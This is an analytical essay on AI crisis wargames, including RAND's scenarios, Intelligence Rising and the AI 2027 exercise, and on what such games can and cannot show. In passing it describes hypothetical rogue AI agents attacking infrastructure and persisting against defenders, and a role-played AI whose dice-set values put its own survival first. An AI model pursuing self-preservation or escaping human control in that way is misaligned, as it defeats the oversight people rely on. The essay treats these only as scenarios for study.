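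Teams advance through four levels by doing research. At the top level, a team can build "radically transformative AI", which includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the game as an AI that acts as an agent in pursuit of goals. Along the way, new applications of AI trigger "concerns", harms that the designers wrote in advance and that players can try to reduce. Each team has its own victory conditions, and in some outcomes everyone loses.

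The facilitator has to make many rulings that no table covers, such as what happens when a state nationalizes a company, or how safe the final AI is. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* opens with a session in Paris played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The US team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The export ban is evidence of what informed people may do when they play the American government, but the higher odds were the moderator's opinion. Because the article is about real risks, a reader could easily mistake the ruling for a finding.

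Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that international agreements kept emerging in their games and running into trouble, that cybersecurity was critical, and that unexpected crises could change the course of AI development. In most games, companies advanced faster than governments could plan for, and government policies were generally reactive.

The designers partly built in that last result. They write that they set up the game so that "unless governments take proactive action on regulation or foresight, companies will race ahead". The limit of two policy actions probably contributes too. If the companies' products raise three new concerns every turn (an invented figure) and a state can address only two, a state that spends every action on them will still have four unresolved after four turns. Still, the players could have regulated early and usually did too little. That part of the result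 reflects their choices, and it would be worth knowing whether real ministers with the same warning would do better.

The race between the teams is even less of a finding, because the game is specifically about race-like conditions. In the highlights that accompany the published article, however, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) make claims about the world, writing that developing advanced AI "typically leads to AI races between states" or firms and that "cooperation is very difficult". In the abstract, they are more careful and describe the lessons as coming from "this simulated environment". Quoting only the highlights leaves out that qualification.

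### What "often" means when facilitators remember it

The findings come from a structured elicitation, a procedure for collecting and combining expert judgments. The team had encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after every game, describing what happened and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage or agreements between states. Facilitators completed the form for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

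Alexander Saeri, an author who had not run any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators the forms from their own sessions. Each facilitator then separately listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know about the next ten years of AI, which storylines and strategies recurred, and how running the game had changed their own views. Together, they then sorted the answers into groups and discussed them.

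A phrase like "in most games" is therefore based on what three people agreed they remembered. It should mean at least 22 of the 43 games, but even an event recorded on all 17 forms would be documented in only 40 percent of games. If 15 of the 17 forms mentioned governments falling behind, that could have happened in anywhere from 15 to 41 games, or 35 to 95 percent. The client reports might narrow this range, though some probably cover the same games as the forms.

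The rest has to come from the facilitators' memories. None of them ran more than 20 of the games, and a facilitator who remembers one exception in 20 games would reasonably say that something "almost always" happens. If that facilitator has forgotten four other exceptions, the true rate is 75 percent rather than 95 percent. The facilitators also told each other about their games, so all three might remember a striking episode that happened only once.

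Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. They say that exchanging lessons makes their reflections less independent, and that differences in how they ran the game make their experiences less comparable. They add that the facilitators helped design the game, may have steered its stories in particular directions, and wrote the paper. New facilitators came from the professional networks of existing ones.

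The players were also a selected group. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk, and staff of AI companies played another four. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this made the play more realistic, and it probably did make the moves better informed. But many of these players must already have known the argument that AI leads to races, and their play may partly reflect it.

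This matters a great deal if someone cites the game for how often treaties collapse, but not much if they cite it for a storyline, such as a treaty that collapses after a cyberattack, because one well-remembered game is enough to suggest a storyline. The team could easily improve the evidence by publishing the counts from its forms, since "12 of 17 recorded games" is much more informative than "often".

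### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND's exercises are shorter and more uniform. In a "Day After AGI" exercise, ten to 16 people usually play members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, who have to recommend a response to the president. The exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation. Rich Girven says RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times by October 2025, and describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's undated web page *"Day After" AGI Games* gives the number of simulations as "hundreds".

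*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks around the world and are taking over factories, for reasons nobody understands. RAND wrote both turns in advance, so nothing the players recommended in the first could prevent the second.

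In all four runs, the discussion depended on who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was AI agents, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought it would be very difficult to do both, so they asked for faster ways to trace an attack and looked for steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centers. Every group wanted to strike back at the AI agents but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines.

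The conclusion about tracing attacks is the most solid because readers can check the reasoning without trusting the game. A government mobilizing against China will find it hard to ask China for deep cooperation in the same week.

The list of things players wanted is less informative. It contains seven capabilities, such as backup systems for finance and food, and five plans or "playbooks". Players could ask for these without giving anything up, whereas a real government would have to give up something else to pay for them. RAND's notetakers also included capabilities that the discussion only implied. Smith and colleagues suggest running the scenario again with players who already have a way to trace the attack. If those groups made clearly different decisions, that would be much better evidence that the capability is worth buying.

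Of the 50 players in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. All four groups thought that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, but four groups is a small sample. Even if they were independent and typical of the people who would face such a crisis, the result would be compatible with a true rate as low as 47 percent, at which all four groups would reach this view about 5 percent of the time (0.47⁴). The players presumably also knew that the exercise was about AGI. Officials in a real emergency would not have that hint and might take much longer to suspect an AI.

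Other scenarios put the same kind of group under different pressures. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe Two Moonshots, a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion program to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company says that it already has AGI and asks the US government for support. Girven reports that a need for credible ways to verify such technical claims came up across the six runs. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, used a scenario called Viral Uplift and proposed capabilities including better biological surveillance and early warning.

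RAND has also used the method with European governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. Fifteen to twenty senior officials played the cabinet in each session. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competing model appeared with similar abilities, few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The government had some leverage over FlowGPT's developer but none over the new model.

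Shamir and colleagues report that without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the officials "spent time debating what they were facing rather than responding to it". Observers saw this happen, and the players were the kind of people who would have to respond, so it is good evidence of a problem. The report also concludes that national agencies lacked a baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attack. A game can't establish that, because the players might not have known about an existing assessment, or the script might have left it out. A minister could find out by asking the agencies.

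### AI 2027 and its exercises

RAND disclaims prediction, whereas *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." *AI 2027* is a written scenario, not a game, but it reports that about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people informed it. In the scenario, a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own research, and by the end of 2027 its systems surpass people at all tasks. In one ending development slows down, and in the other the race continues.

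AI 2027 includes no tally of how its 25 tabletop exercises ended, so it is hard to tell what they contributed. The forecast through 2026 relies heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, none of which a tabletop exercise can measure. The exercises may have been more useful for the politics, such as whether China would steal the leading AI company's model or how the White House would react. They are therefore not a reason to find the forecast date of superhuman AI more believable, and they should get neither praise nor blame if that date turns out to be right or wrong.

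Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to predicting a third world war in 2027, and say it is valuable in the same way as the US military's gaming of a war over Taiwan. The comparison is fair for political decisions but weaker for the technology, because the designers of the CSIS games could consult missile tests and past landings, while nobody has data on superhuman AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that their subject is an even larger departure from past cases.

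Readers can also mistake a single story for an average expectation. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" because no strange event interrupts it. Each possible interruption is unlikely, so the most likely single story leaves them all out, but at least one will probably happen, and most of the large surprises would slow events down. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance that superhuman AI arrives is 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 8 percent in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance does not pass 50 percent until 2030. In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note that 2027 had been its team's most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

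The team has since turned the scenario into a game for others. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, by Steven Adler, describes a session with about a dozen players, whose roles included a US president, a chief of staff, and one person representing everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. AI abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, whatever the players did. Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values. The roll required the AI to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

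This game can't confirm the scenario's timeline, because the timeline is one of the game's rules. If 50 groups play it and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027 every time, the results are not evidence of when it will actually arrive. The groups might still learn something about what presidents and companies do when they have so little time.

### What a possibility demonstration proves

In each of these games, the players decided some of what happened, while the designers, umpires or dice settled the rest.

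| Game | Settled by the script, dice or umpires | Settled by the players |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | The ladder of AI abilities, the harms, and whether the final AI is safe | Research priorities, treaties, spying, export bans |
| *AI 2027* exercise | The speed of AI progress and the AI's starting values | What governments, companies and the AI try to do |
| Robot Insurgency | The attack, the rogue agents and how far they spread | Whom to suspect, what to shut down, whether to call Beijing |
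| FlowGPT sessions | The models' abilities, the crime wave and the rival model | When to declare a crisis, whether to act against the developer |

A run of such a game can demonstrate that something is possible, because people in a role chose an action and the umpires accepted its result. The choice is evidence about human decisions. If someone claims that American officials would never ask China for help during a cyberattack on the United States, a single group of former officials who want to do so makes that claim hard to maintain. The run is much weaker evidence that the action could lead to that result, since the umpire's acceptance means only that one informed person found the result believable or that the script required it.

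The crisis in Robot Insurgency requires that, by the scenario's date, AI agents can break into many different systems, keep running while defenders try to remove them, and control machinery well enough to run a factory. If they can't do all three, the crisis can't happen as written, however realistically the cabinet behaves. Critics of the December 2025 Baltic game raised the same kind of objection to its Russian troop numbers. Playing out a crisis can't show whether the technical steps are possible, but engineers can test them separately, for example by finding out whether an AI agent can keep copies of itself running on an isolated network while a security team hunts for them.

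Smith and colleagues write that AGI "remains hypothetical" and that it is unclear how a loss of control would come about. They included one in the script because people often describe the potential harm as very large. That is a sensible reason to rehearse a response, but it isn't evidence that a loss of control can happen.

Having a human play the AI, as Adler did, only partly fills this gap. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans. If a person's plan for the AI succeeds, it is fair to infer that the AI would not have needed superhuman cunning to think of it. But the plan may still depend on abilities that the facilitator granted, such as breaking into a bank unnoticed or persuading a general. If the plan fails, a cleverer AI might have found another one.

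### Three citations

In spring 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Participants came from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start assessing and handling the hardest scenarios immediately, citing their "increasing plausibility", how soon they might arrive and how much harm they could do. It calls its findings preliminary.

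At most, the exercise shows that a varied group of informed people judged certain scenarios especially hard for a government to handle. It can't show that the scenarios are becoming more plausible, because one day's discussion contains no trend. Evidence for a trend has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of successive AI models. With that evidence, the recommendation may well be right, particularly the part about assessing the scenarios, which costs little compared with the harm at stake. But the exercise and the trend support different parts of the recommendation, and if a minister asks how we know the scenarios are becoming more likely, the answer should be based on the tests.

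A second citation comes from Rautenbach's *Play to prevent* (2025), a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a security policy think tank. Rautenbach is concerned about AI systems that advise the people in charge of nuclear weapons, and cites research in which language models showed "significant escalatory tendencies" in simulated nuclear wargames. Such games, including those Rivera and colleagues ran in 2024, support the claim that particular models escalated under particular rules and instructions. But in the 2024 study the models played the governments, while Rautenbach is writing about human leaders, who might ignore an AI adviser or trust it too much.

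Rautenbach mostly uses the finding well, as a reason for more research. The commentary calls for experimental wargames in which only some players have an AI adviser, which would directly test the missing step, whether AI advice changes players' decisions. But the sentence about escalation, if quoted alone, would suggest that researchers had already shown that AI advice makes nuclear war more likely.

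Campaigners have used these games to plan strategy. *AGI Animals Wargame* describes a session that the group Sentient Futures ran in Warsaw in September 2025 for 19 leaders of the animal movement. The organizers adapted the *AI 2027* exercise and gave it a starting scenario that they described as amateur forecasting. People played governments, AI companies, meat producers, advocates, funders and the media over four rounds and three hours, and the organizers then drew lessons for campaigns.

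This game can be cited as evidence of which approaches experienced advocates try when AI changes their field quickly, and perhaps of which approaches conflict. It is weaker evidence of how other people would respond, because the organizers chose all the players for their influence on the animal movement, even though they matched roles to players' expertise. Someone playing an AI company might know that industry well and still give in to an animal charity more readily than a real executive would. The movement could test a promising tactic on someone from a real company before building a campaign around it.

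### Whether they are the best evidence available

Supporters of AI crisis games start from the lack of precedents. Smith and colleagues expect US policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises and incidents, because AGI's effects could be large but are too uncertain to legislate for in advance. They argue that analysts have to study such crises before anyone knows the details, and that games are useful when nobody is sure which factors matter. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite earlier research that found games to be one of the most "feasible" techniques for anticipating AI futures, though feasible techniques are not necessarily accurate. Rautenbach adds that players, unlike survey respondents, face consequences for their choices.

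*Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), goes much further. It calls wargaming "the only tool the U.S. military has" to prepare its leaders for AI-enabled war, and presents the American victory at Midway as the result of years of games. But the Japanese staff had also gamed Midway before losing the battle, and the US Navy had learned from the other parts of Perla's cycle of research as well. ARI itself lists serious faults in the Pentagon's current games, including unsound adjudication and designs that are hard to replicate. These faults are a good argument for funding better games rather than relying on the results of the current ones.

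The more modest case for AI crisis games is persuasive when the aim is to predict human decisions. Green's role players forecast decisions in conflicts about twice as well as people who only thought about them, and there is no historical record of a cabinet dealing with a rogue AI. Green's conflicts were between people, so the advantage may shrink when one party is a machine, but it is hard to name a better method for predicting what the people will decide. Tests of AI systems are more informative than games about what those systems can do, and trends in their performance are more informative about when they will be able to do more.

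Critics worry that vivid games make a danger seem more likely than it is. A reader on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the organization behind *AI 2027*, objected that the scenario cites tabletop exercises and expert feedback as support but has not been through traditional peer review. Peer review would not have settled when superhuman AI will arrive, but the reader has a point about the exercises, because "25 tabletop exercises" sounds like a lot of evidence even when nobody has said which claims the exercises support.

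Adler's title says that a crisis simulation changed how its author thinks about AI risk. That change could be useful, since someone who has spent hours looking for ways to survive as a misaligned AI may better understand what such a system would try and which human quarrels it could exploit. But the game should not make that player more convinced that real AI systems will be misaligned, because the misalignment was decided by a roll of the dice. Dark Winter's infection rate was likewise built into the exercise, so the exercise was not evidence for it.

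Organizers could also use the dice to measure how often players make this mistake. They could privately ask every player, before and after the game, how likely it is that the first very powerful AI systems will be misaligned, then compare sessions where the dice produced a misaligned AI with sessions where they produced a well-behaved one. The dice contain no information about real AI, so any systematic difference would come from the experience of the game. If the average estimate rose from 20 to 35 percent after a bad roll but only to 23 percent after a good one, 12 of the 15 points would be the effect of having watched things go wrong. The organizers would need many sessions to measure this reliably.

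A frightening game would raise its players' estimates of a danger by about as much if the danger were small, so their alarm afterwards is not evidence of how large it is. If most people underestimate unfamiliar dangers, the game may still bring their estimates closer to the truth, and raising awareness is one of the stated aims of Intelligence Rising.

### Games that end well

A reassuring game has the same limits. If the dice in Adler's game had given the AI humanity's values and the players had signed a treaty in the last round, the session would still have been weak evidence that very fast AI development can turn out safely, because the dice would have solved the hardest technical problem and the facilitator would have decided whether the treaty held. *AI 2027* has a hopeful ending that was written after the first one to show a better way things could go, so its inclusion doesn't indicate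 how likely it is.

A game that ends well can still show that people in certain roles can reach an agreement when they are short of time and distrust each other. Players repeatedly reached agreements in Intelligence Rising, and the terms may be the most useful part of those agreements. A government could ask people who inspect data centers or trace computer chips whether anyone could detect a violation of those terms.
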